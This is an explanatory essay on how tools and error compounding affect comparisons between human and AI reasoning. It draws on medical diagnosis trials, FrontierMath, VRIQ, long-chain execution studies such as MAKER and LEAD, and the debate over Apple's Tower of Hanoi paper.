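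*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial with a similar design. Physicians diagnosed five cases from their own knowledge, then reassessed them with either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR, a model specialised in rare diseases. The trial's website recorded how long they spent on each case, which can help show whether a tool improved their reasoning or just led them to spend more time. The graders did not know which tools each physician had used.

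A model can score much higher than doctors who have references. In a study summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians answered written cases about how to manage a patient's care. Those with conventional resources scored 34%, those with GPT-4 scored 41%, and the model under test had a median score of 89%. These results don't include a group without resources, so they can't show how much the references helped.

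Scores for "unaided doctors" are hard to compare between studies even when the tools are the same. The clinicians in the AMIE study read a complete case report and could list ten diagnoses. Microsoft's doctors had to gather the facts through questions and tests and then commit to one answer. The AMIE clinicians scored about 14 points higher. That gap is close to the difference between Microsoft's two groups of doctors, so readers could easily mistake the effect of a test's format for the effect of a tool.

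### Mathematicians with laptops

FrontierMath is a set of about 300 mathematics problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate exercises to questions that leading researchers find difficult. The research group Epoch AI held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to get a human baseline, and reported the results in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, and each team had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. Teams could use the internet and write programs in any language, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

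OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved 5 of the 23 problems (22%). The teams solved between 3 and 6 each, and 19% on average, so the model's lead over the average team was less than one problem. Each problem the model solved was also solved by at least one team.

Together, the eight teams solved 8 of the 23 problems, or 35%. The model therefore did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined, even though people had the same tools in both comparisons. The combined score draws on more expertise, since no team had experts in all four advanced fields, but it also gives people up to eight attempts at a problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI considers 20% to 30% a reasonable range for human performance in the contest.

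The tools in this contest could supply facts, exact calculation and a record of earlier work, but the teams mainly lacked time and specialist training. Someone can find a theorem in algebraic geometry with a search engine but can't learn to use it in an afternoon. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, whereas participants who answered a survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite one. A longer contest might therefore have raised the human score substantially. The published account does not list the model's tools, so it is unclear whether the model could run code as the teams could.

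Epoch AI also estimated how people would do on the full benchmark, which has a smaller share of research-level problems. Reweighting the results by difficulty gave 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams combined. The same adjustment gave o4-mini-medium about 37%, but it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the human estimates are doubtful too. The contest took place in 2025, and Epoch AI expected AI to clearly exceed the human range by the end of that year. Newer models score far higher than o4-mini-medium, so its near-tie with the teams is now mainly of historical interest.

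### Puzzles with tools on one side only

In *VRIQ*, a test of visual reasoning, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) changed the model's tools but not the people's. They collected 1,391 multiple-choice puzzles like those in intelligence tests, some with abstract shapes and others with images of real objects. People or models have to continue a sequence, find the odd one out, complete a grid, or work out how an object would look after a rotation.

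OpenAI's o3 attempted all the puzzles twice, once without tools and once with a code interpreter that could crop, enlarge and rotate images and run other programs. Twenty volunteers each solved 30 puzzles with no time limit. Their instructions allowed breaks but did not mention paper or image tools. The results, in percentages of correct answers, were as follows:

| | o3 without tools | o3 with tools | People |
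|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstract puzzles** | 33.8 | 50.4 | 90.3 |
| **Real-object puzzles** | 55.8 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| **Real objects: rotation** | 40.2 | 91.8 | 98.3 |
| **Real objects: 3D visualisation** | 48.6 | 96.4 | 96.7 |

On three-dimensional puzzles with real objects, the model without tools solved about half as many as people did. With tools, it solved about as many as they did. A report that gave only one of these results could describe spatial reasoning as a major weakness of the model or as an ability about equal to people's, depending on which result it gave.

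The table has no results for people with an image editor. This hardly matters for the real-object puzzles, because the volunteers already got 97.7% right and could have gained at most 2.3 points. Tools might have helped them more with the abstract three-dimensional puzzles, where they scored 85%. But o3 scored 35.2% on those even with its own tools, so better tools for people could only have increased their lead.

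VRIQ requires little factual knowledge, so the tools must have helped in ways other than supplying facts. In one puzzle about compasses, o3 rotated an image and compared it with the possible answers. A person would have to imagine the rotation and remember it, or perhaps turn the screen. The code interpreter could also measure and count. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues point out that the tool condition also gave the model more computation, so the experiment can't show which of these produced the gain.

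Tools did not always help. In one puzzle, o3 spent almost six minutes on a grid of circles. It cropped the image 13 times and tried eight times to detect the circles automatically, but still miscounted them and failed to find the rule.

A model's tools can affect its score as much as its age does. The best 2026 model on real-object puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 78.2% without tools, less than the older o3 scored with them. On abstract puzzles, however, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher without tools (70.9%) than o3 did with them (50.4%). Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not test the 2026 models with tools, so their results may understate what these models can do.

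The amount of text a model is allowed to write also affects the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol could produce up to 16,384 tokens per puzzle, while the shared test program limited other commercial models to 1,024. The lower limit is like giving a person much less paper for notes.

### How often tools change the winner

The studies differ both in what their tools could supply and in whether anyone worked without them:

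| | Knowledge | Exact calculation | Intermediate results | Same people tested both ways? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft's doctors, 2025** | Withheld | Seldom needed | Probably visible in the chat | No |
| **Clinicians in the AMIE study** | Withheld, then supplied | Seldom needed | Case report available | Yes |
| **FrontierMath teams** | Supplied by the web | Supplied by code | Laptops | No |
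| **VRIQ volunteers** | Seldom needed | Not specified | Not specified | No |

Of these, only the AMIE study compared the same people with and without a tool, and that tool mainly supplied knowledge. None of the studies isolated the effect of giving people a tool for exact calculation or a place to store intermediate results.

Search and reference materials reduced the models' lead in diagnosis but did not reverse it. In the four-digit multiplication example, a calculator reversed the ranking because it carries out the whole task once someone enters the numbers. A doctor using a medical reference still has to decide what to look up, which findings matter and when the evidence is sufficient. Tools are therefore more likely to change who does better when they can do the part of the task that people get wrong.

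This explanation fits the results, but it remains tentative because so few studies have varied people's tools. A better test would randomly assign similar people to work without references, with an offline library, or with the library and a code interpreter, and give everyone the same questions and time limit. Running the model with matching tools would then show whether each tool helped people and the model equally.

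## Why do long chains of reasoning fail, and what do tools repair?

Researchers can measure the separate benefits of exact calculation and stored intermediate results more easily in models than in people, because they can run the same model thousands of times with different tools. Most of the evidence comes from *long chains*, tasks of many steps where each step depends on the ones before it. These studies mainly test *execution*, which means carrying out the steps of a known method without error, rather than the separate problem of finding the method.

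### How small errors add up

Suppose a reasoner gets each step right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error spoils the result. The chance of getting all n steps right is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step chain succeeds about 37% of the time and a 255-step chain about 8%.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, disks of different sizes start in a stack on one of three pegs. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number.

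| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 255 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | 37% | 8% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| **99.9%** | 90% | 77% | 37% | 693 steps |
| **99.99%** | 99% | 97% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Reasoners that get 99% and 99.9% of steps right score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the more accurate one can complete a chain about ten times as long. The same applies to people, so a tool that prevents nine out of ten slips lets someone reason through about ten times as many steps.

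Real errors are seldom independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for AI agents, calls independent compounding a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed as a law. Runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. METR found a similar pattern in GPT-5, which always completed many tasks and always failed many others.

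Long chains of reasoning fail partly because errors can lead to more errors. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models look up words in a dictionary and keep a running sum. The models became less accurate at each step as the chain grew, and mistakes already in the text made further mistakes more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before each answer removed the effect of earlier mistakes.

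Attempts to correct a mistake can also introduce new ones. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. The small model Qwen3-4B made its first illegal move at step 23 of 127. A version trained to reason at length got 89 moves right, then stopped to look for a better route and lost track of where the disks were. Seven of its eight attempts to correct itself introduced new errors.

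### Why people and models need to write things down

People can hold only a few intermediate results in their heads. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) estimated that people can repeat back about seven items in order. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, Cowan (2001) lowered the estimate to about four for people who cannot rehearse or group the items.

Multiplying 4,827 by 6,394 in one's head goes well beyond these limits. Even someone who adds each row to a running total has to remember the seven digits of 1,901,838 and the eight digits of the original numbers while working out the last row.

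The Taiwanese study of mental arithmetic allows a rough estimate of how often people make errors. If each two-digit product took five steps and errors were independent, the 59.6% success rate would mean about 90% accuracy per step. Seventeen such steps, the minimum for a four-digit product, would succeed about 17% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because people also have more to remember at each step of a longer problem.

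Language models have a different limit. Almost all are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. A network with 32 layers has 32 stages of processing per token, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a product of two twenty-digit numbers. A problem that needs 100 steps, each depending on the one before, may not fit into a single pass.

A chain of thought gets around this limit. The model writes down the result of one step, and that result becomes part of the input for the next pass. After 100 tokens, a 32-layer network has gone through 3,200 stages in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves that, under standard assumptions about computation, a transformer that writes enough intermediate tokens can solve problems that a single pass cannot. The proof shows that suitable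 weights exist but does not guarantee that training will find them.

Written steps therefore give a model extra computation as well as memory. A sheet of paper mainly gives a person memory.

In an ordinary chain of thought, a model can only add text, so it can't replace old values as Turing's person with an eraser can. It has to find the current value among all the outdated ones. *SKILL.state* (2026) describes the same problem in AI agents, whose harnesses usually add every action and result to a growing record. It proposes a harness that stores the current state separately. At each step, the model receives only the instructions, this state and the latest observation.

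### An error rate that grows with depth

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that writing out the steps stops being enough as a chain of reasoning gets longer, because the model also becomes more likely to make an error at each step.

In their main test, a model had to put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. Turning 3 1 2 into 1 2 3 takes two swaps, since the 3 has to change places with the 1 and then with the 2. A puzzle's *depth* is the fewest swaps that solve it, and depths went up to 60. A program carried out the model's swaps and checked whether the final order was exactly right.

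The paper assumes that the chance of an error at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

Here ε₀ is the basic error rate, γ is how fast errors increase, and L is the number of steps over which the model can keep usable track of its own text. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues use ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L = 150. The error rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, reaching 4% at step 20 and 7% at step 50.

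The chance of getting all m steps right is the product of the chances at each step. Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, this product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the error rates. The numbers from 1 to m add up to m(m + 1)/2, which gives

P ≤ exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L))

The term mε₀ represents ordinary compounding, and the other term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. For GPT-4o at 22 steps, the two terms are 0.44 and 0.25. They sum to 0.69, and exp(−0.69) is about one half.

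| Depth | Constant 2% error | Growing error | GPT-4o's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 82% | 77% | 78% |
| **22** | 64% | 50% | About 50% |
| **30** | 55% | 34% | 34% |
| **50** | 37% | 10% | Below 10% beyond this depth |

Guo and colleagues fitted the values to these same results, so the close match is not independent confirmation. A statistical test did favour a growing error rate over a constant one, though they describe the extra decline as modest over the depths they measured.

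The paper's *deterministic horizon* is the depth at which accuracy without tools falls to one half. It was between 19 and 31 steps for the twelve models tested, including 22 for GPT-4o, 27 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 31 for o3-mini. The limit is much lower when answers must be more reliable. According to the formula, GPT-4o's chance of success falls to 95% at about 2.4 steps.

### What the solver did

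On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models got 17% to 42% right with a chain of thought alone and 76% to 94% right with a solver as a tool. The solver checks every order it can reach with one swap, then with two, and so on until it finds the target.

This solver does the whole puzzle, so the model only has to describe the puzzle correctly and copy the answer. The remaining failures came from formatting and copying mistakes. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on what tools can add. Their experiment doesn't measure how much a more limited aid, such as a place to store the current order, would help.

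Other kinds of help made little difference. Telling the models how many swaps they needed raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points, and encouraging them to write more raised it by about one point. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 perfect solutions added 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformer's design limits performance, but one small model trained on 5,000 examples is weak support for such a general claim.

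### How far the horizon applies

The paper's claims cover only tasks in which the model has to track one correct state exactly, such as following the variables in a program, and not writing, summarising or other work with many acceptable answers. Most school arithmetic problems are also too short to reach the horizon.

The twelve models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. The reasoning models also ran at medium effort, so Guo and colleagues regard these models' horizons as lower bounds.

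A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, got much further on a different task. In Mohsenvand's test, it failed one of 20 sums of thousand-digit numbers, which is about one error in 20,000 digits if its errors were independent. Part of the difference comes from the task, because a sum carries only a single digit forward, while a row of 16 items can be in any of about 21 trillion orders. The horizon of 19 to 31 steps therefore depends on the model and on how much it has to track.

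Guo and colleagues' explanation for the growing error rate is also incomplete. In a transformer, *attention* sets how much weight each earlier token gets. They propose that attention spreads out as the text gets longer, which makes the current state harder to find. They measured this spread in five open-weight models and found that accuracy was lower where the spread was greater. But both change with depth, so the correlation does not show that the spread lowers accuracy.

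They calculate that the measured spread accounts for about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the other 89% to a loss of attention to the tokens that hold the state, but they did not measure that loss separately.

### Correcting errors without a solver

A model can complete much longer chains without a solver if its harness corrects errors along the way. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. This small model does not reason at length before answering, and it had no calculator, code interpreter or solver.

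Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the harness puts into the next request. The requests leave out the rest of the history, so they do not grow longer with each move. The error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the researchers added disks.

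Splitting the task this way isn't enough by itself, because at 99% accuracy per step the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. MAKER therefore samples each move several times and accepts an answer only when it has k more votes than any other.

The effect of this rule is easy to calculate if every vote is independent and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Switching every vote gives a series that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original series has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. These are the odds that the vote picks the right answer, and the corresponding probability is

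pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The results for a model that is right 99% of the time are:

| Required lead (k) | Odds that a step is right | Average votes per step | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 99 to 1 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| **2** | 9,801 to 1 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| **3** | 970,299 to 1 | 3.1 | 34% |
| **4** | About 96 million to 1 | 4.1 | 99% |

With a required lead of three votes, the system would make about one error on average in the whole puzzle. Raising the lead to four makes success almost certain. Each additional vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

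This works best with very small steps. If each request covered many moves, the model would rarely get them all right, and the number of requests needed to get enough matching answers would grow exponentially with the number of moves in each.

In the actual experiment, the model's error rate was closer to one in 1,000, and Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. The harness also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning was more often confused in those answers. The system completed the puzzle without an error. The first three votes settled most moves, but one move took 18 rounds of voting.

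The votes were not perfectly independent. Over the whole puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the harness accepted long or badly formatted answers. Discarding such answers removed some of these shared errors. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, by contrast, the model never got the same step wrong in two separate runs.

This result limits what we can conclude from the deterministic horizon. Guo and colleagues' formula describes one continuous chain of thought, while MAKER in effect starts a new chain at every move. The formula gives GPT-4o a 2.1% error rate on its first step. At that rate, a system that accepts each move once it leads by five votes would complete a million steps about 99.5% of the time, if the votes were independent. A system could therefore complete a million steps using a model that usually fails after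 about 20 in a single chain.

The harness stored the position and counted the votes, but it could not solve the puzzle. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only its execution.

### Steps that voting cannot fix

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model gets a certain step right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it is ten.

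In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle with n red pieces at one end of a row, n blue pieces at the other and an empty cell between them. The two colors have to swap ends by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models had the strategy but no external tools.

In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of 8% or less at every step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were nearly free of errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave a red piece out of a long row of red pieces, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. The hard steps differed between models, so a vote among several models might avoid some of the shared errors.

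In Pushkin and Abbé's method, called LEAD, the harness first prompts the model for the next move several times. If all the answers agree, the harness accepts the move. If they differ, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. The harness rejects sequences that contradict the move already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the remaining sequences.

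The longer sequences help because a model can find a move easier when it starts from an earlier position. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two or three moves earlier. A short history can therefore improve accuracy, though a long history full of mistakes lowers it.

The success rates for o4-mini were:

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | Single steps with voting | LEAD |
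|---|---|---|---|
| **11** | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| **12** | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| **13** | 195 | 0% | 76% |

The gain required many more tokens. With 13 pieces of each colour, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for single steps with voting. With 17 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle 80% of the time, using about 43.5 million tokens.

A much simpler tool, such as a short program that counts the cells in the row, might have prevented many of these failures. A missing or extra piece changes the row's length, so the program would catch the mistake without having to solve the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé did not test this because they wanted to measure the models' own abilities.

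### Which tools help with which tasks

Srivastava and colleagues tested nine models on the same tasks without tools, with a calculator, with a Python code interpreter, with web search, and with all three. Their benchmark generates new problems of 44 kinds, from adding lists of numbers to filling in Sudoku grids, and a program checks the answers.

The results for GPT-5 on six kinds of problem, in percentages of correct answers, include:

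| | No tools | Calculator | Code | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Division** | 78.6 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 78.8 |
| **Sorting** | 87.2 | 87.4 | 96.4 | 87.4 |
| **Fibonacci sequences** | 58.4 | 72.6 | 84.2 | 58.6 |
| **Sums with letters for digits** | 45.6 | 58.2 | 69.8 | 45.8 |
| **Tower of Hanoi** | 34.2 | 35.1 | 78.4 | 34.4 |
| **Sudoku (9 × 9)** | 12.3 | 12.8 | 67.2 | 12.4 |

The calculator helped most when the task was entirely arithmetic. It barely helped with the Tower of Hanoi or Sudoku, which are hard because they require tracking positions and searching through possibilities. A program can do both because it stores exact values in variables and can return to an earlier state after a wrong guess.

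Web search made almost no difference, since nobody had published the answers to these new problems. But it raised GPT-5's score from 72.1% to 89.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, whose answers are online.

Even with code, GPT-5 solved only 67% of the Sudoku grids, although a short program can solve any of them. A model still has to recognise that it needs a program, write it correctly and read the result. GPT-5 made successful tool calls 94% of the time, compared with 41% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

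Some of the gains are hard to interpret. GPT-5's scores without tools on the ten hardest kinds of problem average 37.6%, but Srivastava and colleagues report 50.3% for the whole set, perhaps because they weighted the variations differently. GPT-5-nano's score on easy problems rose from 58% to 96% when it had all the tools. In another of their experiments, the same model's score rose from 52% to 96% when it could reason for longer, so some of the gain credited to tools may come from a longer chain of thought.

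A tool can also do the individual steps and leave the model to connect them. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested this with MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short code in 64 rounds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had tools for the calculations in each round, but it had to choose the calls and copy four large numbers from one round to the next. It completed the procedure in a run of more than 190 tool calls, even though one wrong digit would have spoiled the result.

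On other tasks, tools help little or make the model much slower. Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026), in *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, gave GPT-4o access to a database of facts and a procedure for planning its searches. Its accuracy on questions about events rose from 47.5% to 67.5%, but the average time per question rose from about 8 seconds to 317. These figures come from only 40 questions, half of which the researchers had also used to tune the system. Planning and web search did not consistently improve the model's persuasive replies to online posts. That result is weak evidence about persuasion, because the researchers scored each reply by how many words it shared with replies written by people.

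### Long chains with the models of late 2026

Newer models still do worse as chains get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one mechanical event must trigger the next. On one set of tasks, the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 without a coding harness dropped sharply at about five steps. The scores of GPT-6 Astra without a harness and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code declined more gradually, but at 13 steps both were about a fifth of what they were on short chains.

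GPT-6 Astra did best in OpenAI's Codex harness, where its scores stayed comparatively stable. A coding harness lets a model run and revise its program, which may explain the difference, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of that feature from the effects of the rest of the harness.

Exact calculation can't repair a chain that already contains a wrong result. If an agent picks the wrong column of data, for example, a code interpreter will still calculate that column's average correctly. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on long data analyses and classified their mistakes. Errors specific to long tasks, such as forgetting an earlier result or returning to the wrong version of the data, ranged from 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 to 69% for the worst-affected model. The largest group consisted of steps that were correct in themselves but relied on an earlier wrong result.

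Models also have trouble finding where a chain went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gave six models records of failed runs and asked them to identify the step that caused the failure. On software engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 picked the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. On much shorter scientific tasks, the best model picked the exact step 63.2% of the time. It may therefore be easier to check each intermediate result as it appears, as accountants do when they reconcile the books every month, than to search for the mistake after the final answer turns out wrong.

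## What did the Tower of Hanoi dispute show?

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published evidence that AI models fail completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles are large enough. The models had to write out every move and could not run code, although a short program can solve such puzzles almost instantly. Some readers took the failures as proof that the models could not reason, while others blamed the rules of the test. Much of the argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi, the disk-and-peg puzzle from the previous section.

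### Why each disk doubles the work

The largest disk can move only when nothing is on top of it and another peg is empty, so all the smaller disks have to be on the third peg. To move n disks, the player therefore moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest disk once, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

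One disk takes 1 move, so two disks take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. Adding 1 to both sides of the formula shows that M(n) + 1 doubles with each extra disk. That sum is 2 for one disk, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

A player can move each smaller stack in the same way, until only one disk is left to move. This method fits into a few lines of code and is a common exercise for beginning programmers. Carrying it out by hand takes no further insight, but the player has to keep track of every disk at every step.

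### What Apple tested

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap ends of a row, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

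The researchers mainly compared models that reason at length before answering with similar models that do not. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 against the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator then followed each list of moves. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, but a Tower of Hanoi solution did not have to be the shortest possible.

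On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved nearly all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with five disks. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus puts its accuracy at less than 80% with seven disks and close to zero with eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks and none with nine.

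The models also reasoned less near the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most attempts were far below the token limit. Before that, they had reasoned more as the puzzles grew. The drop was largest in o3-mini.

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues included a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that execution was the problem, because the algorithm determines every move. The algorithm for Checker Jumping gave much less guidance. It tries each possible move and goes back when it reaches a dead end, so the models still had to search for the solution.

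Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the puzzle sizes at which those models failed reflect the technology of early 2025.

### A person with a computer as the standard

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the kinds of examples in their training data. He saw the Apple results as strong support for this view. But he conceded that they had a weakness as an argument against language models, because many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

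Marcus answers that people invented calculators and computers because people make such mistakes. He thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, should combine "human adaptiveness with computational brute force and reliability". In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he points out that cars have more stamina than people and calculators don't make arithmetical errors. He also thinks that people fail at the Tower of Hanoi mostly because they lack memory, a limit that shouldn't apply to a machine with gigabytes of it.

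This argument changes the baseline from a person to a person with a computer. Someone with a computer can solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes about a million moves, by writing or finding a short program. A model that has to write out the moves in one long answer can't match that, and neither can a person without a computer. The higher standard makes sense for anyone who wants to rely on an AI system, just as a bank expects its software to add correctly even though clerks make mistakes.

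The point about memory is less convincing. A model's gigabytes of memory mostly hold what it learned in training. During the test, it kept track of the disks through the text it had written, so it was closer to a person with paper than to a conventional program that stores the position exactly.

Several critics replied to Apple that models can solve the puzzles by writing code. Marcus agrees that some can, and counts this as evidence for *neurosymbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as logic or program code. He has recommended such hybrids for years, and he thinks a success with code shows what the network lacked without it.

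He also defends the ban on code, comparing it to a mathematics teacher who asks students to integrate a function by hand to assess their understanding, even though software could do it instantly. Shojaee and colleagues use the same analogy in their revised paper. They believe tools make AI systems more helpful and raise their scores but do not improve their reasoning.

The exam analogy and the higher standard require different baselines. A teacher who bans software compares students who all work without it, so the matching baseline for the Tower of Hanoi is people without a computer. Shojaee and colleagues tested no people. One of them, Iman Mirzadeh, told Marcus that their argument did not assume that people have no limits. It was based on how the models reasoned and on their failure to benefit from the algorithm.

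A teacher would also be unlikely to test understanding by asking for 255 moves. Asking a student to solve the puzzle with three or four disks and explain the method would reveal more. A student who explained the method correctly but made a mistake at move 43 would probably get most of the marks, whereas the simulator counted such an answer as a complete failure.

Shojaee and colleagues support the ban with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Shojaee and colleagues take this to show that someone can use tools well without understanding the problem. But the person in the room is carrying out a procedure, as the models had to when the prompt contained the algorithm. If carrying it out perfectly would not prove that a model understood the problem, its mistakes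 are only weak evidence that it didn't.

### A child with real disks

Marcus writes that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn to do the puzzle with practice. But a child with a wooden set has a different task from the models. The disks show the current position, so the child doesn't have to remember it. The child can also see when a disk is too large for the one below, put it back and try again. The models could keep track of the position only in their own text. They had to produce the whole list of moves, giving a disk and two pegs for each, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong.

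The wooden set is a tool because it stores the intermediate results. A child who dictated all the moves without looking at any disks would be a closer match for the models. Researchers could also make the tasks more alike by showing a model the new position after every move, as the harness did in GPT-4.1-mini's million-move solution.

### The length of the answers

The most popular reply to Apple was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Marcus says in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that it was full of errors and that Lawsen had written it as a joke. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and has since corrected several mistakes. Some of the paper's objections are still valid.

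One objection is that the models ran out of output tokens. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens to write. The table shows how many tokens the full answer needs, and how often a model would get every move right if each move had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| **7** | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
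| **8** | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| **9** | 511 | 5,110 | 60% |
| **10** | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| **12** | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| **13** | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can write out the solution for 12 disks but not for 13, so Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. But the limit can't explain failures with eight disks, where the answer takes up only about 4% of the allowed tokens. Lawsen accepts in the corrected version of the reply that the models failed well before the limit.

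Lawsen now suggests that the models chose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This probably accounts for some failures. In the Apple tests, though, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, so those answers would have been wrong even if the models had finished them.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that small errors could add up to a collapse. They calculate that a model that gets 99.99% of moves right would solve the 13-disk puzzle less than 45% of the time. They are right that Shojaee and colleagues should have compared their results with such a calculation. But a constant error rate does not fit the results. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it should roughly square the success rate. A model that solved 80%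 of puzzles with seven disks should have solved about 64% with eight, but Claude solved almost none.

The position of the first mistake also suggests that the models made more errors per move on larger puzzles. If only the number of moves mattered, a model that often gets through 127 moves with seven disks should seldom fail within the first 50 moves with eight. A possible reason for the higher error rate is that the models wrote out less of their work. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles they went straight to the final list of moves without writing out each intermediate position, which is like doing long multiplication without writing down the rows.

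Khan and colleagues compare the model's drop in effort to a person giving up on planning thousands of moves in their head. Whether giving up was sensible depends on what the model could have achieved with more effort. With eight disks, it had plenty of room left to write down every position.

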